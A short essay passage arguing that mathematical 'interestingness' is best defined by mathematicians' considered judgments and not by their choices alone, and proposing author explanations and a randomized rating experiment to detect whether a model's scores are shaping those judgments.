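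Interestingness should probably be defined by what mathematicians would value after working with a result and considering the alternatives. If it were defined strictly by what they choose, a score that changed their choices would do no harm, because they would be getting what they now find interesting. Most people would probably reject that conclusion if the new choices produced less understanding, fewer connections between fields and fewer useful methods. Considered judgments are harder to observe than choices, but a score cannot satisfy them merely by becoming popular.

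Mathematicians' tastes can change without capture. For example, computers led many mathematicians to take more interest in fast algorithms, for good reasons that did not depend on any rating. Lehalle's proposal that authors explain their choice of problem would help separate the two cases, because readers could see whether the explanation still made sense without the score. Researchers could also ask two randomly chosen groups of mathematicians to rate the same theorems, showing one group a model's ratings first. Any difference between the groups would show how far the model's ratings were influencing the judgments used to test them.
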